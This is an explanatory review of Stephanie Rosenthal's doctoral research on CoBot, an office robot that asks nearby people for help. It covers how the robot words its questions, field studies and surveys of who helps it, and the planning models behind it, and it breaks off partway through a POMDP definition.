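# Stephanie Rosenthal's doctoral research on robots that ask people for help

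## What the thesis proposed and the robot it was built on

CoBot is a wheeled robot that runs errands in the office buildings of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It carries objects between rooms, delivers spoken messages and escorts visitors, navigating the corridors on its own. It has no arms, so when an errand leads to another floor, it drives to the elevator and asks a person there to press the call button. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues describe the rest of the exchange in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*. The robot asks which of the two elevators is going its way, offers both as choices on a touch screen, and says "Please hold the elevator door." Once inside, it asks someone to press the button for its floor and to tell it when the elevator gets there.

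In her doctoral research in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, Stephanie Rosenthal proposed that a robot can finish tasks beyond its own abilities if it asks the people around it for help. Her advisors were Manuela Veloso, an artificial intelligence researcher whose group runs the CoBot robots, and Anind Dey, who studies how people interact with computers. Her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists fifteen papers that she wrote with one or both of them from 2009 through 2012. Her 2012 thesis is titled "Human-Centered Planning for Effective Task Autonomy", although the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists it as "Human Modeling and Interaction for Effective Task Autonomy".

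Veloso (2013), in *Planning for Symbiotic Robot Autonomy*, a talk to a workshop on robot planning, summarized the thesis as having two aims, functionality and usability. Functionality means that help from people lets a robot do complex tasks, and usability means that the robot should direct its requests to people who are available, accurate and willing. In Veloso's scheme, the robot senses its surroundings and then plans whether to act or to ask. It can ask a person to sense something for it (where am I?) or to do something for it (press the button). The scheme also includes a model of the possible helpers, which can cover where they are, how easily they can be interrupted, what they know and what they gain by helping. The robot can therefore plan to ask for help, taking into account the drawbacks and chance of success, and not only when it is stuck.

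Most of the work used CoBot, which Michael Licitra designed and built. The second version, CoBot-2, has a base that can drive in any direction, a camera, a depth sensor, a laser range-finder and a tablet computer. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* page, it was released to everyone in the Gates Hillman Center, a campus building, on September 23, 2011, and was fully booked for the first three hours. Veloso and colleagues report a two-week deployment in which CoBot-2 ran for two hours every weekday on four floors. Over a hundred occupants registered to use it, and it completed 140 tasks and covered 8.7 kilometers.

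### Uncertainty and missing abilities

A robot can need help because it is physically unable to do something or because it lacks information. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, expressed both through the probability *p* that the robot will succeed at an action. For opening a door or picking up a cup of coffee, CoBot's *p* is zero because it has no arms. Neither practice nor information will change that, so a person has to do the job. For driving to a room, *p* is between zero and one because CoBot may be unsure where it is, and a single fact from a person can be enough help.

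The CoBot of 2010 used the strength of WiFi signals to estimate where it was, a process called localization. Its software kept a large set of guesses about the robot's position, grouped them into clusters, and took the weighted average of the best cluster as the location. The software treated this estimate as unreliable if the guesses in the best cluster were spread too widely (the threshold was a standard deviation of 200 centimeters) or if they led to different next moves, such as turning or driving on. When CoBot asked for help, the visitor it was escorting clicked on a map to show where they were. The software then replaced its guesses with new ones scattered randomly around that point, to allow for an imprecise click.

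Rosenthal and colleagues tested how much such answers helped on an 818-meter tour of twelve meeting rooms, all on one floor. CoBot made the tour without help and then under four different rules for when to ask. With help, the median spread of its guesses fell from about 81 centimeters to between 64 and 75, and it backtracked less. When the rule required both warning signs to be present, CoBot asked 8 questions and finished in 1,653 seconds, compared with 1,692 seconds without help. When either sign was enough, it asked 62 questions and took 2,015 seconds, the slowest result.

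The gain under the best rule is small and depends on having a helper nearby. The time spent waiting divided by the number of questions is eight seconds under all four rules, which is plausible for a visitor who walks beside the robot. But if each of the 8 answers had taken five seconds longer, the advantage over driving alone would have disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that information from people reduces uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that asking saves time when the robot must first find someone to ask.

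The boundary between the two kinds of limitation can also change. CoBot-2 at first could not perceive when the elevator had reached its floor, so it relied on riders to tell it. Veloso and colleagues later trained a classifier to read the illuminated floor numbers through the robot's camera, with asking a person as the fallback, but such training cannot enable CoBot-2 to press the elevator button.

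### Symbiotic autonomy

The 2010 paper defined a symbiotic relationship as one in which the robot performs tasks for people and people help the robot in return. The robot and the person act separately and coordinate only when one of them needs something. A person can help by performing an action for the robot or by giving it what it lacks to perform the action itself. Later papers call the design symbiotic autonomy. In *Contexts for Symbiotic Autonomy*, Capobianco, Gemignani and colleagues (2016) credit that term to the 2010 paper and describe it as a general philosophy of robot design. They mention it alongside "symbiotic robotics", a name other researchers had used in 2006, so the broad idea of robots that rely on their surroundings is somewhat older than CoBot.

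Earlier robots had also asked people questions. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) studied collaborative control, a form of remote driving in which the robot can ask its operator questions, such as whether it can drive through a gap shown by its camera. The operator gives the driving commands and also helps the robot with perception and judgment. Eight volunteers tried the system in a cluttered laboratory, in sessions of about an hour. Some left questions unanswered for long periods while busy steering. One got tired of a run of questions and ignored them until the robot would not move. Fong and colleagues concluded that human assistance is a limited resource, and that people stop cooperating with a robot that asks too often.

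The experimenters had staged some of those questions by feeding the robot false temperature readings and secretly using a remote emergency stop to stall its motors. A Wizard-of-Oz study goes further, with a hidden person controlling the robot while the participants believe it is autonomous. Researchers can then measure how people respond to a behavior before anyone has built a robot that produces it, but they cannot learn whether a real robot would ask at the right moment or make good use of the answer.

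In sliding autonomy, control over parts of a task shifts between the robot and a human operator. Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon developed a version for teams of robots that would assemble large structures in orbit, with a few operators on Earth. A later National Science Foundation project deals with a similar handover in semi-autonomous systems, which its abstract on Grantome, a grant database, describes as working alone under some conditions but possibly needing manual control to complete a task, as in driving. The project's planning problem includes whether the person is paying attention and ready to take over.

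Rosenthal and colleagues said their design differs from collaborative control and sliding autonomy in two ways. The first is that the robot and the person help each other in a symbiotic relationship, while in the older designs one side helps the other without benefiting in return. This does not seem quite right, because an operator who drives a robot through a laboratory normally wants something done there and answers its questions for that reason. The second difference, which is more convincing, is that a person can direct the robot's actions in the older designs, while neither partner directs the other in the symbiotic one.

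### Supervisors, bystanders and occupants

In older designs, the person who answers the robot's questions is usually a supervisor, assigned to monitor the robot and correct or direct it. A bystander is a passer-by who may help but has no ongoing relationship with the robot. Rosenthal's work relies mainly on occupants, who work in the building, benefit from the robot's services, and can be found at a known place.

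She objected to supervisors because they do not scale. If every robot needs a person to watch it, ten robots need ten people, and the labor that the robots save goes into watching them. During the two-week deployment, CoBot-2 spent 9 hours and 13 minutes on its tasks. About a quarter of that time, an average of one minute per task, was spent waiting for help. It waited 62 minutes for help with the elevator and 78 minutes for help from the people who had booked the tasks. A supervisor on duty throughout would have had little to do for most of the remaining time.

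One operator can cover several robots, as the designers of sliding autonomy intended, so this arithmetic is an argument only against giving each robot its own supervisor. But an operator in a distant control room cannot press an elevator button, so a robot without arms needs someone nearby to do it.

Bystanders are nearby and don't have to be paid, but a robot cannot count on meeting one, and a stranger has no particular reason to stop. Robots on public roads may have nobody else to ask, yet *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, a later thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that asking someone nearby does not yet seem to be a common strategy for them. A robot knows where to find a building's occupants, and they have a reason to help it. For example, a person who has booked a delivery wants it to arrive, and will probably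 take the parcel off the robot when it does.

The elevator is a less clear case. Veloso and colleagues rely on people who are already riding, since pressing an extra button takes them almost no effort. Most of these people work in the building, but they resemble bystanders in that CoBot-2 has no advance information about who will be there. Even people who had never booked a task helped the robot in and out. The researchers read this as support for symbiotic autonomy, in which people help so that the robot stays available to serve them, but politeness or curiosity would explain it just as well. In the first days of the deployment, occupants followed the robot around to see where it was going and how it worked. Rosenthal's office study, which surveyed who would help and how often, tests more directly what occupants will do.

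### Help and oversight

The people who help CoBot do very little overseeing, in the sense of watching the robot, correcting it or taking over from it. They provide a fact or some physical help when it asks, and it continues to choose its own actions. For example, if a rider wrongly tells CoBot-2 that the elevator has reached the floor the robot needs, it drives out, discovers the mistake from a marker outside the doors that identifies the floor, and plans a new route that includes another request for help with the elevator.

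Occupants still decide which errands the robot runs and when, and they can cancel them on a website. The research group also provides some supervision, since CoBot-2 emails the group if it has waited more than five minutes for help, though this was seldom necessary. The 2010 paper's statement that the partners "do not control or direct each others' actions in any way" is therefore too strong for the system that Veloso's group deployed, although it holds for the choice of each next step.

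Under this arrangement, CoBot can also be lost without asking for help. It asks for directions when its own calculations show a problem, and in 2010 it checked whether its guesses about its position agreed with one another. If the guesses agree but are wrong, the robot detects no problem, and none of the people around it is responsible for noticing the error.

This autonomy is human-centered because the robot's plans take people's wishes into account. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote those wishes into the planning problem as pairs ⟨*s*, *c*⟩, where *s* is a condition and *c* is the cost to the team each time the condition comes true. There is a cost when a visitor arrives late to a meeting or is still waiting for a drink, and for each question the visitor has to answer. Among the plans that reach the goal, the robot should choose the one with the lowest cost to the person, which may mean tolerating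 more uncertainty before it interrupts. CoBot-2's route planner applies the same principle and can favor hallways where people in the offices enjoy watching the robot go by. Rosenthal's later planning models add the chance that a particular person will be there to answer and that the answer will be correct.

Someone has to specify how much a question burdens the person asked, and that burden differs from person to person. In 2010 five people who had never been in the building followed CoBot through four meetings each. The robot gave them all the same information and asked nearly the same number of questions. Four thought it asked too many, but three of them would still use it again. The fourth would use it again only if it asked fewer. The fifth had no complaint about the questions and would also use it again. Five visitors are far too few to show how common each reaction is, but no single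 estimate of the burden would have fitted even these five.

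## Experiments on what a robot should say when it asks a question

Interrupting someone is worthwhile only if the answer is right. In 2010 CoBot treated every answer as correct. Under the planning rules that Rosenthal and colleagues wrote for it, a visitor's reply to "where am I?" replaced the robot's old location. A click on the map had much the same effect, because the software allowed for an imprecise click but not for one on the wrong hallway.

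CoBot would have had trouble detecting such a mistake, because a wrong answer could immediately bring the spread of its guesses back under the 200-centimeter threshold, just as a right one could.

A supervisor is less likely to mislead the robot because they have watched it work and know roughly what it can perceive. Someone in a hallway may not know what it has been doing or what it needs. If CoBot asks that person "Where are we?", they could truthfully answer "the seventh floor", "near the kitchen" or "Pittsburgh", and none of those answers would be enough for the robot to decide which way to turn. The five visitors who tried CoBot in 2010 had some warning, because the experimenters had told them that the robot sometimes got lost and would need help with its location.

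People can also be wrong about a robot's abilities when everything is going well. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that understood only the names of objects and asked a very simple question to work out what a person wanted. Participants told the researchers they thought it could understand phrases like "on the left" and might be following their gaze, but it could do neither. Someone who thinks a robot is following their gaze might well answer its question by looking at the right object, and the robot would learn nothing.

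### Four types of state information

Rosenthal had the robot describe its situation as part of the question. With Veloso and Dey, she distinguished four types of state information that a robot can give: the context around it, its prediction of the answer, its uncertainty about that prediction, and feedback about the sensors it used for the prediction.

Suppose CoBot has lost track of its position near a meeting room. With no state information, it would just ask "Where are we?" To give context, it would ask "I have turned a corner and there is a door on my left. Where are we?" It could add a prediction by saying "I think this is Room 7101", and state its uncertainty by adding "but I am not sure". To give feedback about its sensors, it would also say "I am going by the strength of the WiFi signal."

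Each addition could help in a different way. Context narrows what the question is about. A prediction means the person only has to check one room number, and saying that the robot is uncertain suggests that the check is worth making. The remark about WiFi implies that the robot has not read the sign on the door, and the person can read it in a second. But every addition also makes the question longer, and someone on the way to a meeting may stop listening before the end.

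Kruijff and Brenner were working on the same problem from the perspective of dialogue. In *Phrasing Questions* (2009), they argued that besides naming the missing fact, a robot should make clear what its question is about (transparency) and what kind of answer it is looking for (scaffolding). They related both to common ground, meaning what the robot and the person already share. *Phrasing Questions* also discusses making the robot's intentions and beliefs clear, and proposes an algorithm for phrasing questions.

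Rosenthal's four types all serve transparency, but none specifies what form the answer should take. Somebody who understands CoBot's situation may still reply "near the kitchen". On the real robot, the screen determined the form of the answer. A visitor who has to click on a map can't give a vague answer, and Rosenthal and colleagues called this "the most specific question it could ask". CoBot-2's touch screen also limited the answer, by offering a choice between two elevators. This affects how to interpret the experiments on wording, since some of what makes an answer usable may come from the buttons and maps rather than from what the robot says.

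### Building blocks and finding rooms

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey published two experiments on the four types in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2012. Both were Wizard-of-Oz studies, with a hidden person controlling the robot. The first used a toy robot and questions about recognizing shapes, and the second used the group's own mobile robot and questions about localization. In both, they measured the accuracy of people's responses.

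*Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about the paper, describes the tasks. In the first, Pittsburgh residents built structures from children's blocks while a RoboSapien V2, a toy humanoid, watched. The robot had to record the color and shape of the blocks at each stage, and it could ask the builder to identify them. In the second, the mobile robot led people through a building and could ask for help finding a particular room. In both tasks, participants had limited time for their own work and were free to ignore the robot.

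The time limit is a good feature of the design, because a volunteer with nothing else to do will probably think hard about any question, even one the robot asks badly. The people CoBot meets in a hallway have somewhere to go. According to the blog post, people put little effort into questions that seemed irrelevant to them.

The same combination of state information produced the most accurate answers in both experiments. The paper's abstract does not name the combination, but the blog post reports that the robots had to put a question in context to get a correct answer, and that people answered more carefully when a robot expressed uncertainty. It is less clear whether the prediction and the sensor feedback also improved accuracy.

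The agreement between the two experiments is stronger evidence than either result alone. A question can include or leave out each of the four types, which gives sixteen possible combinations (2⁴). When researchers compare that many, one will score highest even if the wording makes no difference, and its lead will look larger than it really is. But if all sixteen were equally good and both experiments tried all of them, there would be only about a one in sixteen chance of the same one winning both. The two tasks were also quite different, since a builder knows the blocks at least as well as the robot does, while a person walking through a building may be unsure of the location too.

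The researchers also asked experts in human-robot interaction to predict which combination would be best. The experts chose a different one, and it led to less accurate answers. This is a useful warning against designing a robot's questions by intuition. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison used new participants, because a combination picked for its high score has an advantage over the others on the same data.

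A 2009 paper by Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, cited in the 2010 paper on CoBot, also deals with how robots' questions affect the accuracy of people's answers. Its experiment is most likely the block-building study that they later published alongside the one on localization. The evidence on robots therefore seems to come from two experiments, and counting the 2009 paper as a third would probably mean counting the same participants twice.

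The hidden operator makes this kind of comparison possible. An autonomous robot gets lost at different moments with different people, so one participant might face an easy question and another a hard one. An operator can have the robot ask everyone a question at the same point in the task and change only the wording. But the experimenters then also have to decide how often the robot's predictions are right. Predictions that are nearly always correct will make people's answers more accurate even if people simply agree with them, while predictions that are usually wrong may make them less accurate. The best combination for a scripted robot is therefore the best one for an autonomous robot only if the two make mistakes at a similar rate.

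### Saying "I am not sure"

*Ask The Right Question* reports that when the robots expressed uncertainty, people were more sympathetic, took more care over their answers and responded more readily. Yet they did not seem aware of when the robots were uncertain.

So stated uncertainty appears to have changed both people's effort and their willingness to help. Its separate effect on accuracy is less clear, because more care usually leads to better answers but does not guarantee them. People may have failed to notice because "I am not sure" works like ordinary politeness, which softens a request but is easily forgotten, or because they were too busy with blocks and corridors to keep track of what the robot had said. Researchers who only asked people afterwards whether the robot's uncertainty had influenced them would probably have concluded that it had no effect.

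The effect may not last on a robot in daily use. CoBot asked about its location only when it was uncertain. If a robot like that says it is uncertain every time it asks, the statement no longer distinguishes one question from another, and people who hear it each week may stop responding to it. An experiment that includes the phrase in only some questions cannot detect such a decline.

A robot could give a number instead, but CoBot's numbers were not suited to the purpose. The 2010 software that Rosenthal and colleagues describe calculated the robot's ability to move from two quantities. The first was

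*p*₁ = 1 − *D* / (2*t*),

where *D* is the spread of the guesses in the best cluster and *t* is the 200-centimeter threshold. If *D* was larger than *t*, the software set *p*₁ to zero. The second, *p*₂, was the largest share of those guesses that agreed on the robot's next move. A spread of 80 centimeters, which is about the median when CoBot drove without help, gives a *p*₁ of 0.8.

A person who heard "I am 80 percent sure" would take it to mean that the robot is right four times out of five. But the researchers chose the formula so that *p*₁ reaches 0.5 at the threshold, which is convenient for deciding when to ask, and did not derive it from how often CoBot was where it thought it was. This problem doesn't arise in a Wizard-of-Oz study, because the operator can have the robot express any degree of doubt. A robot on its own would need a record of its successes and failures at each level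 of uncertainty before it could give an accurate percentage.

### Questions about other people's data

Rosenthal had also studied questions from software that has no body. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (Rosenthal and Dey, 2010) identified the five features used most by earlier systems that ask people to classify data: uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of context, a prediction of the answer and a request for user feedback. This list is similar to the one for robots, except that context is split in two and the program requests feedback from the person.

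In the first of Rosenthal and Dey's two studies, people who used an activity recognizer (software that infers what someone is doing) labeled their own data. In the second, participants sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were from their work activities. Rosenthal and Dey scored these answers against the strangers' own reports.

*Paper Reading #21* (2011), a student's summary of the paper, reports that all five features had a positive effect. When the program asked for feedback, some people reconsidered why they had chosen a label and changed it to a better one. The summary also reports that prior familiarity with the data did not affect people's accuracy.

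If that last finding carried over to robots, a passer-by who got the right state information could answer as well as someone who had followed the robot all day. That would help a design that relies on people who have not been watching. However, the people who labeled their own data and the people who labeled a stranger's were doing different tasks, so their equal accuracy may be partly a coincidence. The study also counted a label as correct when it matched the user's own report. How interruptible someone feels is largely a matter of what they say, but whether a robot is outside Room 7101 does not depend on what anyone reports.

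### Wrong predictions and wrong answers

The prediction carries the clearest risk of the four types. If a robot says "I think this is Room 7101" and is wrong, someone who would otherwise have looked at the door may believe it.

Research on witnesses offers some evidence about this. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment by Cindy Bethel's team in which 100 people watched a slide show of a man stealing money and a calculator from a drawer. Either a person or a small robot called NAO, again controlled by a hidden operator, then questioned them. Some of the questions mentioned objects that had not been in the scene. When a person asked these questions, witnesses' recall was 40 percent less accurate than that of witnesses who had not received false information. The article presents questioning by a robot as a way to avoid this.

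People may therefore be less easily swayed by a machine's suggestion than by a person's. If so, a wrong prediction from CoBot would do less harm than the same mistake from a colleague, but a correct prediction would also help less. The comparison is loose, since the witnesses had to rely on memory, while CoBot's helpers can usually check by reading a sign.

A robot can also be more cautious in using people's answers, because better wording will not prevent every wrong one. *How Much Should a Robot Trust the User Feedback?* tested this with 24 users who trained a robot to recognize poses by active learning, a method in which the learner chooses what to ask about. Users sometimes gave simplistic answers, which made the robot learn less well. The researchers lowered the robot's trust in the answers, which preserved the benefits of asking even when the answers were inaccurate. *Analyzing the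 Impact of Different Feature Queries in Active Learning* compared open questions, yes-or-no questions and questions that asked for a ranking, and also judged the answers by how accurately the robot could recognize poses afterwards.

CoBot could have applied the same remedy to its map by moving most of its guesses to the place where the visitor clicked and leaving a few where they were. This would have made the robot slightly less certain after a correct click, but after a wrong one it would still have had some guesses near its true position, and the next WiFi readings could have favored them.

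## Field studies and surveys of who helps a robot, and how reliably

In a study published in 2012, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey measured how often CoBot could find help from people in their offices. A hidden operator drove the robot to every office on one floor of a university building in nine trials over three days, making 702 visits to 78 doors. The door was open on 130 visits, and the robot got help on 78 visits.

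People helped at 60 percent of the open doors, which is encouraging for a design that relies on occupants' goodwill. But a robot that picked a door at random would get help only 11 percent of the time. Unavailability was a much bigger obstacle than refusal, as 572 of the 624 visits that brought no help ended at a closed door.

Seven offices gave 36 of the 78 responses, an average of about five each in nine visits, while the other 71 offices together gave 42. If every office had been equally likely to help, the top seven would have given a little over 20 by chance. The average for the whole floor is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular office will help.

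The number of open doors fell as the study went on. Occupants may have had more meetings or worked elsewhere, or they may have closed their doors to avoid a robot that came by about three times a day. If they were avoiding the robot, the study itself reduced the number of people available to help. The researchers also tested whether a gift made people more willing to help and found no significant effect, but with only 130 open doors they could easily have missed a modest one.

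CoBot made three kinds of request, which took increasing amounts of time:

| Request | Response rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Give the room number | 57.5% | 30.1 seconds |
| Move chairs | 62.5% | 55.6 seconds |
| Write a note | 50% | 88.3 seconds |

Writing a note took almost three times as long as giving a room number, but the response rate was only 7.5 percentage points lower. The widest gap in response rates, between the chairs and the note, could easily be due to chance if the robot made each request at about a third of the open doors. There is therefore little sign here that people refuse to help a robot because a task takes a minute longer.

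### False reports of help

Every room number that people gave CoBot was correct, but some people agreed to move chairs or write a note and then told the robot they had done it when they had not. If the response rates include those people as helpers, they overstate how much help the robot got with these two longer requests. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) cited the office study as showing that office workers would leave their offices to move chairs for a robot, which was evidently true of some workers but not of those who only said they had moved them.

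Effort is one likely reason, since a false report about the chairs saves most of a minute and ends the robot's visit politely, while a false room number is no easier to give than the true one. Some people may also have meant to do the job later, or thought the robot only needed them to agree. Lying to a robot may feel less serious than lying to a colleague, particularly if the robot seems unable to check. The occupants knew they were in a study, which would normally make people more careful, so false reports could be more common in everyday use.

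The remedy depends on what the robot can check. If CoBot needs the chairs out of its way, it will soon find out whether they are still there. It could ask the person to hold a note up to its camera, or ask somebody else to confirm that the note exists. It could also rely less on people whose reports have proved false, much as *How Much Should a Robot Trust the User Feedback?* lowered a robot's trust in its users' answers. To learn whose reports are false, it would need to check some reports even from people it has no reason to doubt.

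### What people say they would do

The five visitors who followed CoBot in 2010 had a more immediate reason to help, because it was bringing them drinks and leading them to their meetings. Most of them told Rosenthal and colleagues that they would use the robot again even though it asked too many questions.

On a scale from −2 (too many) to 2 (too few), three visitors rated the number of questions −1, one rated it 0 and one rated it −2. Only the visitor who chose −2 would not use the robot again. That person gave the drinks and the information about meeting hosts and labs a score of 1 each. Another visitor scored the same services −1, 0 and 1 and would still use CoBot again. The questions, rather than disappointment with the service, therefore seem to have put off the visitor who chose −2. An office worker interrupted for someone else's delivery gets even less in return at that moment than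 these visitors did.

Rosenthal and Veloso studied such interruptions with a web survey of 50 people recruited through a Carnegie Mellon site that advertises studies. The survey had 100 questions and took about 45 minutes. The first half showed maps of a building and asked which of two people the robot should approach for help with an elevator or a coffee machine. In the second half, respondents imagined that the robot was asking them.

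Seventy-five percent of respondents said the robot should choose the person closer to the place where it needed help, but some preferred a person farther away if the robot would pass that office first. Most respondents would walk up to 15 meters, and 17.4 percent would help from anywhere in the building. For help with the elevator, 60 percent wanted the robot to look for someone already there before it disturbed an office, and 80 percent wanted the same for help with coffee.

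People's stated willingness to help depended, to a statistically significant degree, on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked them that week, and how recently it had last asked. They also disliked making a pointless trip: 69 percent said they would help again within eight hours if they had walked to the elevator and found nobody else there, compared with 47 percent if someone else had turned up in the meantime. Even in the second case, 83 percent said they would help again at some point.

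The findings of the survey and the office study agree most closely on the importance of availability. Willingness is harder to compare, because the survey did not necessarily reach the people whose doors CoBot visited. Survey respondents imagined being asked for help, whereas most of the real visits failed before CoBot found anyone to ask. The survey's results on repeated requests are consistent with the falling number of open doors, but they do not show that the requests caused the fall. A survey like this is also unlikely to detect false reports, since few people would predict that they will claim to have moved chairs they never touched.

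Neither study shows how people would behave in a hospital, or in an office where the robot has been running for a year. The office study covered three days on one floor of an academic building, where people may be unusually patient with robots. Novelty could also have raised the response rate. Rosenthal and Veloso found that people at the elevator were quicker to help while CoBot was new.

### Later studies in offices and public places

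Later field research has mostly studied robots among strangers, most of whom do not help. In the 2026 Delft thesis, *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, 12 percent of random bystanders were willing and able to help a stuck robot. CoBot got help on a similar share of its office visits, 11 percent, but the two figures measure different things because most of CoBot's failures were at closed doors. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reviews work on sidewalk robots and notes that field evidence from streets is still limited.

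A robot in a public place can't get help from people who don't notice it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, stopped a remotely controlled robot at a puddle full of leaves in three places on a Sydney campus. Two lenses on the robot flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read a request for help. Individuals or groups helped 29 times in 15.5 hours, or about once for every 450 people who passed, based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic.

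The robot did not get more help in busier places. The busiest path had almost four times the traffic of the sidewalk where the trials began, but slightly fewer episodes per hour (1.8 compared with 2.2). The researchers added a waving flag and later a beep. The beep made more people glance at the robot but did not significantly increase further engagement. The robot's novelty did not help much either, although no other mobile robots were operating on the campus or in the wider area at the time.

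Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realized that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it might be stuck but did nothing. Five of them thought of the robot as someone else's property, and three felt unqualified to help. Some passers-by looked around for the person in charge.

These reasons support Rosenthal's decision to rely on occupants, who are more likely than strangers to know whose robot it is and that it is allowed to ask them for help. The support is indirect because none of these studies had the same robot make the same request of both groups.

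People may be less reluctant to help a robot that is obviously in trouble. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, cites earlier research on passers-by in Tallinn who freed delivery robots stuck in snow, and the suggestion that the robots' cuteness encouraged them. However, in a virtual-reality experiment, *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) found that people felt more empathy for a robot that expressed emotion when asking for help, but trusted its competence less.

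*I Can't Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a direct spoken request gets more help than a silent one. In the study, a robot approached people in two university buildings and asked for directions. An operator controlled it throughout, but in half of the sessions a sound-wave display replaced the operator's face and software made the voice sound robotic. When the robot seemed autonomous, people gave directions in response to 34 of 151 requests (23 percent). When the operator's face was showing, they did so for 34 of 51 (67 percent). People also offered extra help, such as walking the robot to its destination, in 26 percent of interactions with the face and 3 percent without it.

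The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the face may not explain all of it. Each version was tested in only two sessions, on different days, and three of the four were in the same building, so the mix of people differed between versions. The apparently autonomous robot also had a black screen whenever it was not speaking. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using staffed robots as evidence, because people who can see an operator may be helping the operator.

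Location and presentation also affected how visitors to a Japanese science museum responded to a request to fill in a questionnaire. In *Impact of Table-Top Robots on Questionnaire Response Rates at a Science Museum*, Natori, Iio and colleagues (2025) had a small autonomous robot make the request. In a corridor beside the exhibits, 10.3 percent of people filled in the questionnaire, compared with 6.0 percent when a loudspeaker made the same request and 3.5 percent with neither. Near the exit, the rates were 3.2 percent with the robot and 1.2 percent with the loudspeaker. Natori and colleagues suggest that visitors in the corridor took the robot for part of the exhibition. Filling in a questionnaire is different from helping a robot in trouble, but the drop from 10.3 to 3.2 percent shows that a rate measured in one spot may not hold in another, even within the same museum.

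The robot also got shorter answers in the corridor, where people wrote about half as much in the free-response section as they did when nothing prompted them. The researchers suggest that the prompts drew in people without strong opinions, who would not normally have responded. The office study had a more serious version of this problem, because people who said yes to CoBot had not always done the job.

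None of these later studies measures how common false reports are. Liang and colleagues deliberately did not score the directions for correctness. In the Sydney study, the robot could always proceed safely, so "keep going" was the right answer even from someone who had not looked, although people commonly examined the puddle first. The evidence that some people claim to have helped when they have not therefore still comes from Rosenthal's three days of trials.

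Studies in public places have also not followed up the finding that help was concentrated in a few offices, because they rarely observe the same person twice. Liang and colleagues, for example, excluded people who had taken part before. One exception is *Qualitative Research of Robot-Helping Behaviors in a Field Trial*, in which Yamada, Kanda and Tomita analyzed 72.25 hours of video from a shopping mall and found 47 cases in which a robot handing out leaflets dropped one. A visitor who had abused the robot and then helped it prompted the analysis. If people can change that much within one visit, a single encounter reveals little about how someone will respond to the robot the next time.

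## Planning when, where and whom to ask, and how the plans performed

CoBot's first rules for asking did not account for differences between helpers. The visitor it escorted in 2010 was always beside it, so the robot only had to decide when to ask. Rosenthal and colleagues compared four rules, under which the robot asked when its guesses about its position were too spread out, when those guesses called for different next moves, when either condition held, or only when both did.

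| Rule | Questions | Of these, in hallways | Driving time | Waiting for answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 1,666 s | 0 s |
| Guesses spread out | 25 | 16 | 1,523 s | 200 s |
| Guesses conflict | 38 | 10 | 1,495 s | 304 s |
| Either sign | 62 | 19 | 1,511 s | 496 s |
| Both signs | 8 | 0 | 1,547 s | 64 s |

All four rules shortened the driving on the twelve-meeting tour, but CoBot saved more driving time than it spent waiting only under the "both" rule. Counting its stops to replan, it finished 39 seconds sooner under that rule than when it asked no questions, and about six minutes sooner than under "either".

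The "both" rule avoids questions whose answers would make little difference. Most of the questions under the first rule came in hallways, where the robot's next move is to keep going regardless of its exact position. Conflicting guesses matter less when they are close together, because the robot can act on its best estimate. CoBot could handle either sign alone by replanning as it drove. It had to stop and collect more WiFi readings only when both signs were present, so that was a sensible time to ask.

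The paper gives no error bars, and a crowded corridor could explain the 39-second difference, which is about 2 percent of the tour. The six-minute gap between "either" and "both" is much more believable because it comes from 54 extra questions.

### Confident errors

None of the four rules makes CoBot ask for help when its guesses about its location agree on the wrong hallway. A stricter threshold would mostly make it ask more often when it already detects a possible error.

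The best reply is that a confident error need not last. CoBot checks its position before every move, and new WiFi readings will usually start to conflict with a wrong estimate. The guesses then spread out and the robot asks for help, though it loses some time backtracking. This defense is reasonable for driving along a corridor but fails for actions the robot cannot undo, for which it would need a record of how often its confident estimates had been right. The tour did not test this reply, because Rosenthal and colleagues reported the spread of the guesses but not their distance from CoBot's true position.

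### Availability, accuracy and cost

A robot that has to go and find a helper also needs to compare people. Rosenthal's method builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan when a robot is unsure of its own state. The robot keeps a probability for each place it might be, and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every move and observation. For each possible belief, a solver works out which action should bring the most reward in the long run. Asking a question reduces the reward at first, but it can increase the total if the answer leads to better moves.

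An earlier model, the oracular POMDP, let the robot ask someone who was always present and always right, with a fixed penalty for asking. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaced this ideal helper with people who have limitations, in a model called the human observation provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP). A survey, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), describes the HOP-POMDP as extending the oracular model to handle uncertainty in people's answers.

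In a HOP-POMDP, each person has a known place *s* and can help only there. Three numbers describe that person:

Availability: *α*ₛ = Σ *p*(*o* | *s*, ask), summed over every reply *o* except silence

Accuracy: *η*ₛ = *p*(correct reply | *s*, ask) / *α*ₛ

Cost: the robot loses *λ*ₛ if the person replies, and nothing if they do not

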